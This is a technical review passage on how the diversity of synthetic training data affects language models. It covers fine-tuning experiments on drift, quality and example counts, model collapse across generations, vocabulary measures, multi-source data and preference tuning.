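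Drift and quality are separate from diversity, though they often change with it, and an experimenter can try to hold them fixed. But at a fixed budget, adding more kinds of examples means having fewer of each kind.

### Seven levels of diversity

*What Matters in LLM-generated Data* reports an experiment on two tasks, answering questions about long texts and writing the last sentence of a five-sentence story. GPT-4o wrote seven training sets for each task, with about 32,000 questions or 30,000 stories per set. To make the question sets less diverse, the researchers replaced some of the 30 questions about each text with paraphrases of others. The least diverse set had about six different questions per text, each in five wordings. For the stories, they varied the number of topics in the prompts. They measured diversity with Distinct-5.

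The table also gives each set's Kullback–Leibler divergence from real data.

| Level | Questions replaced, of 30 | Divergence, questions | Story topics | Stories per topic | Divergence, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.006 | 20 | 1,500 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.008 | 100 | 300 | 2.51 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.009 | 300 | 100 | 2.57 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.009 | 1,000 | 30 | 2.79 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.011 | 3,000 | 10 | 2.78 |
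| 5 | 5 | 0.010 | 6,000 | 5 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.010 | 10,000 | 3 | 3.02 |

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and measured the loss on real questions and stories. The loss generally fell on both tasks as diversity rose, so the main experiment shows no point at which more diversity became harmful.

Models trained on real data still did better than all the others. For the questions, the researchers attribute this to low diversity, since even the most varied generated set covered only a small part of the range of real questions. The generated stories were more diverse than the real ones, so the researchers instead attribute the result there to a *distribution shift*, a systematic difference between the training data and the test data. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 3 means that a typical text is about 20 times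 as probable under one distribution as under the other, while 0.01 means a difference of about 1%. The generated story endings also differed from the real ones in length.

The shift plausibly explains the gap between generated and real stories, but it did not make diversity harmful. The loss fell as diversity increased, even though divergence also rose, from 2.45 to 3.02.

Signs of harm appear only in further tests of the two smaller models on smaller datasets. On question answering, the 124M model got worse as diversity rose, and the 1B model improved and then declined. On stories, more diversity still helped both models. The paper describes these tests as reproducing the main experiment, but the question-answering results differ. The largest of these datasets had 25 questions per text instead of 30, and it is hard to see why so small a cut would reverse a trend.

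The smallest sets are also a weak test of diversity because they contain only five questions per text, drawn at random from the original 30. At the lowest level, those 30 are six different questions in five wordings each, so a draw of five contains 3.8 different questions on average, compared with five at the highest level. The highest level therefore has only 1.3 times as many different questions per text as the lowest, down from five times as many in the original sets.

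The researchers also mixed generated and real data at a fixed total size. Replacing even 10% of the real samples with generated text raised the loss on both tasks. The generated text made the story mixtures more diverse and the question mixtures less diverse, so diversity cannot explain why the loss rose on both.

Another test added generated samples to about 2,000 real ones. On stories, the loss rose as the generated share grew. On questions, the additions generally helped, but the 1B model got worse when generated questions reached 80% of the data, and it learned more from the less diverse sets. This is some evidence in favor of moderate diversity, but adding samples also made the dataset larger, which by itself tends to lower Distinct-5.

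According to the appendix, performance correlates positively with diversity for the 124M model and negatively for the 8B model. The explanation given there is that adding similar questions is like training for more epochs, which helps the small model and makes the large one overfit. Since similar questions reduce diversity, this explanation implies the opposite correlations. The two are consistent only if "performance" means loss, in which case too little diversity harmed the 8B model.

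According to the abstract, moderately diverse data can help when real data is scarce and there is little distribution shift, but "highly diverse generated data has a negative impact". The main experiment contradicts the claim about highly diverse data, since the loss tended to be lowest at the highest diversity levels. The paper concludes more cautiously that high diversity may improve performance and that a distribution shift can harm it.

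### Drift from the target task

The clearest decline in performance at a fixed dataset size comes from training models to write code. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, fine-tuned two code models on 20,000 samples, replacing some of the code samples with general instructions from Alpaca. The table shows the average of four scores, from two sets of programming problems that were each graded with ordinary and stricter tests.

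| General instructions, of 20,000 samples | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | CodeQwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 2,000 | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| 3,000 | 66.2 | – |
| 4,000 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 5,000 | 64.5 | – |

Both models scored highest when a tenth of the data was not about code. The differences are small. On HumanEval, one of the two problem sets, DeepSeek-Coder solved ten more of the 164 problems with 2,000 general instructions than with none. But chance is a less likely explanation because both models show the same pattern. Even with 5,000 general instructions, DeepSeek-Coder did no worse than with none.

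The decline could have come from the variety of the general instructions or from the loss of code samples, and a more controlled experiment in the same paper separates the two. The researchers trained Mistral-7B to apply algebraic rules, such as *a*² − *b*² = (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*), to long expressions. They tested it on a target group of rules, using more deeply nested expressions than those in training. As examples of other rules replaced examples of the target rules, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. When the researchers kept the proportion of these other examples fixed but drew them from more rules, accuracy improved. In this experiment, the harm came from training less on the target rules, and variety among the other rules helped.

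What counts as drift depends on the tests. The same group tested a general-purpose version of Mistral-7B on coding, maths, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Replacing half of its 20,000 maths and coding training problems with more general instructions raised the average score from 39.1 to 44.9, mostly because instruction following rose from 25.3 to 43.9. The code models had performed best with a much smaller proportion of outside data.

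Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, found a similar dependence on the test with natural speech. They trained small GPT-2 models on 100,000 words recorded around one, three, ten or 18 children. Models trained on data from more children were better at predicting a test set pooled from all the children, with a gain of about 0.36 bits per word from one child to 18. However, the similarity of word frequencies in the training and test data explained 93% of the variation in performance, while the number of children explained 67%. Adding children seems to have helped largely because it made the training data more like the test data.

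Replacing most of one child's data with data from other children could make a model worse at predicting speech from that child's surroundings. Models trained on speech from one child's surroundings needed 0.77 fewer bits per word for new speech from those surroundings than for speech from other children's. This suggests that mixing would do harm, but it is not a direct comparison of mixed and single-child training. On grammar tests, the number of children made no clear difference at this training budget.

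The GSM8K experiment in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* comes closest to holding both quality and relevance fixed, and it found no decline in performance as diversity rose. But every synthetic problem was a variation of a problem from the target task, so the experiment did not test diversity beyond that task's range. Text outside the reference data also does not raise the paper's diversity score, so any harm from such text would count as harm from low fidelity.

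### Diversity at the expense of quality

A method that selects samples only for diversity has no reason to avoid bad ones. Bukharin and colleagues studied this trade-off with the full version of QDIT, their selection method. At each step, it adds the sample with the highest value of

(1 − α) · (gain in facility location) + α · (quality rating)

The method selects only for diversity when α = 0 and only for quality when α = 1. ChatGPT provided the ratings for the Alpaca pool, and a reward model, which predicts human preferences, provided them for the other pools.

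They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a model from 2023, on selections from five pools and had Claude 2 compare its answers with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. The winning score is 1 + (wins − losses) / comparisons, so a score of 1 means the models were equally good. The right half of the table covers only the 10% of prompts whose answers had the lowest reward scores.

| Pool | Random | Quality only | QDIT | Random, worst tenth | Quality only, worst tenth | QDIT, worst tenth |
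|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 1.138 | 1.224 | 1.226 | 1.074 | 1.175 | 1.280 |
| Mixed | 0.899 | 0.959 | 0.987 | 0.940 | 0.989 | 0.973 |
| LMSYS | 1.113 | 1.198 | 1.224 | 1.057 | 1.052 | 1.149 |
| Alpaca | 0.929 | 0.920 | 1.026 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.924 |
| Dolly | 0.640 | 0.710 | 0.739 | 0.632 | 0.681 | 0.742 |

Selecting for diversity as well as quality raised the average score by 4.2% across the pools, though more than half of that gain came from Alpaca. The worst-case score improved by 6.3%. This may be partly because a more varied selection is more likely to include something close to each test instruction. For example, one test instruction was a request for help with a short video, and the QDIT selection contained a similar request while the quality-only selection did not.

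These results used α values of 0.7 and 0.9, and values between 0.5 and 0.9 typically worked best. Performance dropped significantly at 0.1, where diversity dominates, and also dropped at 1. The drop at 0.1 is a case of more diversity harming the model at a fixed budget, but the average quality rating also fell. Lower quality is therefore the most likely cause, although the experiment does not isolate its effect.

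In later work, Lee and colleagues selected pretraining data for both quality and diversity. The resulting sets had lower average quality ratings than sets selected for quality alone, yet the models performed better, because ratings miss some of what makes a dataset useful. However, adding diversity to another selection criterion does not always help. In *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (2026), which concerns models that process images and text, selecting for difficulty gave a score of 46.4 on one data source, and adding a topic restriction to vary the selection lowered it to 44.4.

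Some ways of raising diversity damage the text. *Data Diversity as Implicit Regularization* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2024) fine-tuned BERT to recognise complaints among 3,000 tweets, with part of the training data altered by replacing words with synonyms or inserting, swapping or deleting words at random. A swap can turn "my order never arrived" into "my never order arrived", which adds a new text to the dataset but no new information about complaints.

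To discount such changes, they multiplied the Vendi Score by the cosine similarity ρ between the embeddings of the original and altered datasets:

weighted VS = ρ · VS

A set with a Vendi Score of 20 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 18, while a set with a Vendi Score of 30 and a similarity of 0.5 scores 15. As written, the formula compares the datasets row by row, which suits edited tweets because each has an original. Newly generated tweets have no obvious counterpart.

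Ba and his co-workers report that excessive diversity from the word edits could lower accuracy. But with tweets generated by GPT-4o, accuracy fell when generated tweets replaced more than half of the real ones, and diversity had also fallen by then. The weighted score had a correlation of 0.72 with performance on the synthetic sets. When the researchers kept only generated tweets that an existing classifier labelled correctly, they could replace up to 70% of the real tweets before accuracy fell, which suggests that wrong or ambiguous examples caused part of the harm. The filter also made the generated tweets more similar to real ones, so drift away from real tweets may have contributed.

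In the later question-answering and story experiments, replacing only 10% of the real data harmed the model. The outcome measure may explain part of the difference, because loss on real text rises whenever a model has learned a slightly different style, whereas a classifier can stay accurate despite that change.

### Few examples of each kind

If models needed many examples of each kind, spreading a fixed number of examples over more kinds would eventually harm the model. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) tested this in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, using a task that allows exact control. Each sample contains a rule and a string, and the model has to replace the first match. For example, the rule "an becomes o" turns "banana" into "boana". The researchers trained small GPT-2 models on one million samples and tested them on rules absent from training.

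Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with more than 3,000 examples of each rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more rules always did, even with only a handful of examples of each. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules. The study's main result is that more diversity improved performance, although Havrilla and colleagues list it among those in which diversity correlates inversely with performance.

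With 1,000 rules, accuracy dropped steeply once a few of them dominated the data, because many others hardly occurred. With 10,000 or more rules, this imbalance made little difference.

The models needed varied rules, as well as many of them, to generalise. When all the training rules involved one type of pattern, such as strings of repeated letters, accuracy on less restricted rules was zero. Mixing three types of pattern allowed the models to generalise, provided there were enough rules. Llama 2 7B also did better with more varied instructions in a further test, where it had to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the new word.

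This is strong evidence against a general need for many examples of each kind, but the task favours variety. Every rule uses the same skill of finding and replacing, so an example of one rule also helps the model learn the others. If each kind required separate knowledge, such as the tax law of a different country, the model might learn very little from two examples of each.

The evidence from ordinary language is limited but supports the same conclusion. Havrilla and colleagues cite an instruction-tuning study of more than 1,600 task types, in which using more than 64 examples per type made little or no difference. In the story experiment, the loss was still falling when each topic had only three stories on average. Those topics were not all distinct, though, since the paper's short list of examples includes "Betrayal" twice.

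A shortage of data can look like harm from diversity. Lingo and Chhajer trained a classifier on synthetic exam questions after removing near-duplicates. A similarity threshold of 0.85 left only 197 training examples, and they concluded that this small number, rather than the diversity of the questions, limited the classifier. Raising the threshold to 0.90 resolved the problem. The higher threshold added examples but also allowed more similar ones, so the result does not completely separate the effects of size and diversity. It does show why a strict diversity filter needs a comparison at equal dataset size.

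### Models too small for the range

The main evidence for this cause is that the 124M model got worse with more diversity on the smaller question-answering sets. The researchers suggest that small models have trouble with long texts and that varied questions make the data even harder to fit. But the same model benefited from diversity on stories and in the main question-answering experiment.

Model size alone is therefore a poor explanation for the harm. The GPT-2 models that learned to rewrite strings had only about five million non-embedding parameters, and some handled 100,000 different rules. Rewriting strings is much simpler than answering questions about a story, so the harm probably depends on how difficult the texts are for the model rather than on how many kinds there are.

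The training method may also have limited the question-answering models. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. A model that can't fit the data with LoRA might fit it if all its parameters could change. Training loss would help identify the cause. A model that is too small should have a high loss even on its training data, whereas drift can produce a low training loss and a high test loss.

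### Where the decline begins

Drift is the best supported of the four causes, because the algebra experiment varied the proportion of outside data separately from its variety. Lower quality is a likely cause in QDIT and in the edited tweets, but neither experiment held everything else constant. Having too few examples of each kind may still be a cause when tasks share few skills. The evidence for the fourth cause, models being too small, comes mainly from one inconsistent result.

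Even for drift, the turning point differs between settings. In *Only-IF*, DeepSeek-Coder did best with 2,000 general instructions (10%) in a budget of 20,000 samples. With 75,000 samples, the best mixture contained 2,500 samples from outside coding, or about 3%, whereas a 10% share would have been 7,500. For the general-purpose model, replacing half of the data still improved performance.

The reported limits are also in different units. The proportion of general instructions, the proportion of generated tweets and QDIT's α are experimental settings, not diversity scores. α doesn't express the relative importance of quality and diversity as a percentage, because the quality rating and the facility location gain have different scales. Converting the limits to Vendi Scores would not make them comparable, since the score depends on the embedding model and the kernel, and a varied set of recipes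 can have the same score as a mixture of recipes and tenancy agreements.

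## Effects on what the trained model writes

A model can keep its test scores while its writing becomes less varied. A maths test, for example, gives full marks to a thousand correct solutions even if they all follow one template. Less varied writing affects the people who read it and any model trained on it.

### How rare texts disappear

Chance alone can start the loss of diversity. *RAG Collapse* (2026) uses the example of rolling a fair die ten times and then reweighting it to match the rolls. If no 2 came up, the new die can never show a 2. Each face has a 16% chance of being absent from ten rolls, so the first round removes about one of the six faces on average. Repeating the process can remove more faces but can't restore any.

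Text datasets are much larger, but many kinds of text are very rare. The table shows the chance that a random sample of 10,000 texts contains no texts of a given kind.

| Share of the source | Expected number in 10,000 | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 90% |

If a source has 1,000 kinds of text that each make up 0.001% of it, and so 1% in total, a random sample of 10,000 texts will miss about 905 of those kinds. A model trained on the sample has no examples of the missing kinds, and its output becomes the training sample for the next model.

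In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) analysed an idealised model that reproduces the proportions of its training data exactly. When each new model is trained on samples from the previous one, only one kind of text eventually remains, though common kinds take very long to disappear. On average, the chance that two random texts are of different kinds is multiplied by 1 − 1/*M* each round, where *M* is the number of samples. With *M* = 10,000, this chance takes about 6,900 rounds to halve.

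The output of real models can narrow much faster because developers often set the models to favour probable words. They can do this with a temperature below 1 or with *top-p sampling*, which allows only the most probable next words whose probabilities add up to *p*. If four words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, a *p* of 0.9 excludes the last two, however many texts the model writes.

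### Model collapse and its conditions

Shumailov's group named this process *model collapse*. In early collapse, a model loses rare kinds of text. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small Meta model, on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from them, and fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. When no original data remained after the first generation, perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points from 34. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also more text that the first model would never have produced. The output was therefore narrower and more error-prone. The researchers generated text with beam search, which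 looks for the most probable continuation, so the narrowing was not due to chance alone.

*The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023) directly measured the loss of diversity over six generations of OPT-350M. The first generation was trained on human text, and each later one only on the output of the generation before it. Syntactic diversity is the average distance between sentences represented as trees of grammatical relations, and semantic diversity is the average distance between sentence embeddings. All scores are percentages.

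| Task | Writer | Distinct-3 | Syntactic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | people | 70.6 | 4.84 | 43.7 |
| Stories | generation 1 | 44.2 | 4.23 | 41.4 |
| Stories | generation 6 | 38.6 | 1.96 | 42.5 |
| Scientific abstracts | people | 75.0 | 4.52 | 40.4 |
| Scientific abstracts | generation 1 | 48.3 | 3.80 | 39.4 |
| Scientific abstracts | generation 6 | 29.5 | 4.10 | 37.1 |
| News summaries | people | 81.1 | 3.17 | 46.6 |
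| News summaries | generation 1 | 68.5 | 1.65 | 47.2 |
| News summaries | generation 6 | 49.2 | 0.82 | 46.6 |

Much of the diversity gap between human text and generation 6's output already existed in generation 1, so training on synthetic text did not cause that part of the gap. For stories, Distinct-3 fell by 26 points from human text to generation 1 and by less than 6 over the next five generations.

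Guo and colleagues concluded that creative tasks lose the most diversity. Syntactic diversity supports this, since it fell by more than half for stories after generation 1. But Distinct-3 fell more than three times as much for abstracts and summaries as for stories. The sampling settings may explain this difference, because *p* was 0.9 for stories, 0.5 for abstracts and only 0.1 for summaries. Common patterns can also take over. Many real abstracts link to code or data, and later generations added such links again and again.

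In a further test on stories, adding fresh human text to each generation slowed the decline only slightly. Removing the 20% of synthetic texts that a classifier rated least grammatical made the decline much worse, probably because such filters tend to keep conventional sentences.

Both studies mostly replaced old data with new. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding each generation's output to all the earlier data. They pretrained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Test loss rose with each generation when new data replaced old, but stayed level or fell when data accumulated.

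They explain the difference with linear regression, where the exact test error after *n* generations is

replacing: *E* = *c* · *n*

accumulating: *E* = *c* · (1 + 1/2² + … + 1/*n*²) ≤ *c* · π²/6

Here *c* is the squared error after the first generation. When data accumulate, generation *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the training set, so its noise adds only *c*/*i*² to the squared error. After ten generations, the error is 10*c* with replacement and 1.55*c* with accumulation. Dataset size does not explain the whole benefit, because language models still got worse when fully synthetic sets of the same size replaced the old data.

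In this work, however, "collapse" means a rising test loss, not narrower output. In a parallel experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in loss, but later models still stopped producing details such as glasses. Keeping the real data therefore limits the damage but does not guarantee that models will keep producing rare kinds of output. It also does not make generated text as good as real text, as the mixtures of the two in the previous section showed.

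Later work suggests that the warnings of 2023 and 2024 about model collapse were overstated for ordinary training. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites analyses that attribute the most severe results to strong assumptions and predict weaker effects in realistic settings. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still lists poor performance on rare subjects among the early signs of collapse.

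### Fewer words, used more evenly

A measure of diversity can also rise while a model's vocabulary shrinks. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on its own output for nine generations, starting from five English books. When the training text was sampled at a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit, the last generation used 24% fewer different words than the original model in texts of 13,000 words. But the order-2 effective number of words, which gives more weight to common words, rose by 88%.

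Both results can be true because the most frequent words, such as "the", became less dominant. Suppose a text uses eight distinct words, one with a share of 50%, three with 10% each and four with 5% each. Its effective number of order 2 is 3.4. A text that uses only four distinct words, equally often, has an effective number of 4.

Srivastava repeated the experiment at different training temperatures and estimated where each measure changes from a loss to a gain.

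| Order of the effective number | What it reflects | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of different words | 1.035 |
| 1 | Shannon entropy | 0.997 |
| 2 | chance that two random words match | 0.962 |
| ∞ | share of the most common word | 0.927 |

At a temperature of 0.98, orders 2 and ∞ indicate more diversity, while orders 0 and 1 indicate less. At a temperature of 1, the type-token ratio in windows of 100 words rose from 0.746 to 0.841, although the vocabulary shrank. That ratio alone would suggest that training on synthetic text enriches a model's language.

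Fine-tuning on human text sometimes had the same effect: the model used fewer distinct words, and used them more evenly, even as its predictions of real text improved. Neither change is therefore a reliable sign of damage. Srivastava recommends reporting diversity at several orders for texts of a stated length, along with a separate measure of quality. The turning points for the number of distinct words and for the most common word came in the same sequence in four further settings, including a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though this was less certain in Hindi.

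Software can also cause apparent collapse. Srivastava cites work that traced a rapid loss of vocabulary to a program that reused the same random draws in every generation. Changing the random seeds stopped the rapid loss.

### One source, several sources or people

Most developers train on synthetic text once, not for nine generations, and can choose which models write it. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested whether using several models preserves more diversity. They started with the roughly 15,000 instructions and human answers in Dolly and set aside a tenth for testing. For the rest, they created three kinds of training set:

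- *Human*: the original answers.
- *Single-source*: a Llama 3.1 model wrote every answer.
- *Multi-source*: four models, including Llama, each wrote a quarter of the answers.

Researchers made synthetic datasets with twelve small, medium and large models, and fine-tuned the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 with LoRA.

The human answers scored 89.15 for lexical diversity (100 minus Self-BLEU) and the synthetic ones 79.60. According to the appendix, Self-BLEU was calculated between parts of the same answer, although the main text describes a comparison between different answers. The synthetic answers also averaged 243 tokens, against 79 for the human ones, and the comparison does not control for length. The mean of the twelve models' averages is 81.5, so the 79.60 probably gives extra weight to Llama, which had the lowest scores.

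Vocabulary growth is better evidence of a difference in wording because it compares equal amounts of text. In the fitted Heaps' law curves, human answers have about 9% more distinct words than the 8B Llama model's after 10,000 tokens, and 48% more after a million.

Human and synthetic sentences were almost equally diverse in meaning, with average embedding distances of 0.971 and 0.951 respectively. All the writers answered the same questions, which limits how much their content could differ. The average distance also levels off in a dataset with many subjects.

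The table shows the results for the 8B model after fine-tuning. The first column of scores is the original model's perplexity on the fine-tuned model's answers, and the second is the fine-tuned model's perplexity on human answers.

| Training data | Perplexity of its answers | Perplexity on human text | Lexical, within answers | Lexical, across answers | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.30 | 8.33 | 75.1 | 55.1 | 0.955 |
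| Single-source | 1.26 | 11.04 | 73.1 | 53.7 | 0.957 |
| Multi-source | 1.38 | 6.88 | 75.5 | 53.0 | 0.953 |
| Human | 2.68 | 4.34 | 76.6 | 52.1 | 0.968 |

The perplexity results give the clearest support for using several sources. Training on a single source made the model's answers more predictable and its predictions of human text worse, while training on several sources had the opposite effects. But the first column measures how far the answers depart from the original model's usual output, so a model that had learned one unfamiliar style and never varied it could also score high.

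The model trained on human text has the highest lexical diversity within answers but the lowest across answers. The single-source model is the least diverse within answers, and the original model is the most diverse across them. The order across answers is uncertain because those scores come from samples of only 100 answers. The semantic scores did not differ significantly.

For the 70B model, multi-source training led to higher lexical scores than single-source training on both versions, whatever the size of the source models. With large source models, the score across answers was 61.7 for multi-source training and 57.2 for single-source training, compared with 58.4 for the original model. Perplexity on human text was 4.86 with several large sources, 5.71 with one and 5.94 for the original model.

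These results favour mixing sources but do not show that diversity is the reason. All the single-source data came from Llama, the same family as the models being fine-tuned, so the comparison also varies how familiar the text was to those models. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that the sources differ in style and training as well as in number. They also found that fine-tuning often weakened the models' safety behaviour, and that the effect depended on the source and size of the models that wrote the data.

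### Preference tuning and the variety of form and content

Most chat models also go through *preference tuning*, which trains a model towards answers that people or a reward model prefer. Many researchers expect this to narrow the output. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety among bad outputs should not count. They gave Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models, in versions from different training stages, 108 open-ended programming tasks and collected 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns a result for every test input. Two valid programs have the same meaning if they return the same results. The simplest version of their score is

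effective semantic diversity = different valid behaviours / programs written

Suppose two models each write 32 programs. The first writes 20 valid programs with 12 distinct behaviours, and the second writes 30 valid programs with 15. Dividing distinct behaviours by all 32 programs gives the second model a higher score, 0.47 against 0.38, although it shows fewer distinct behaviours per valid program, 0.50 against 0.60.

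The researchers found this pattern in code. The table gives the change from instruction-tuned to preference-tuned models in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). GPT-4.1-mini rated the quality and similarity of stories written for 100 prompts.

| Measure | Code | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |
| Semantic diversity, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
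| Lexical diversity | −0.83 | +1.48 |
| Syntactic diversity | −1.30 | – |

In an earlier version of the paper, whose abstract does not include the story results, Shypula and colleagues concluded that preference tuning reduces variety of form but preserves variety of content. For code, that holds if all 32 programs count, but among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates. A developer with a fixed number of attempts benefits from the higher rate of valid programs, but one who can easily generate more and discard failures may prefer the less repetitive model. For stories, the claim about form does not hold, because lexical diversity rose.

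Guo, Shang and Clavel, in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2025), compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. They also found that lexical diversity rose in stories after tuning, but syntactic diversity fell and semantic diversity fell slightly. For OLMo, an open model whose developers released versions from each stage of training, instruction tuning changed little, but preference tuning raised lexical diversity and lowered syntactic diversity. During pretraining, lexical diversity kept rising after an early drop, while syntactic and semantic diversity soon levelled off.

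The two studies measure different kinds of variety. Shypula's group compared many answers to one prompt, while the benchmark uses one answer to each of many prompts. A model that repeats the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt could therefore do well on the benchmark if the prompts are varied.

Whether models write more diversely than people also depends on the task. In the benchmark's story task, all six models scored lower than human writers on diversity of words, syntax and meaning. In its dialogue task, all six scored higher than people on diversity of words and meaning but lower on syntax. The human dialogues were scripts for people learning English, which probably explains their limited vocabulary.

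Even two measures of syntax can give conflicting results for the same stories. The benchmark reports both the average distance between sentence trees and recall, which is the share of human sentence structures that fall within a model's range.

| Model | Average distance between trees | Recall of human structures |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-NeMo | 58.1 | 65.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 57.6 | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 55.6 | 35.2% |
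| Qwen2.5 | 55.5 | 75.3% |
| OLMo | 53.8 | 39.4% |
| Falcon | 52.6 | 75.0% |

Falcon has the least varied syntax by average distance but the second-highest recall, while Gemma ranks second by average distance and second to last by recall. Average distance, like other intrinsic measures, does not show which human structures are missing from a model's output.
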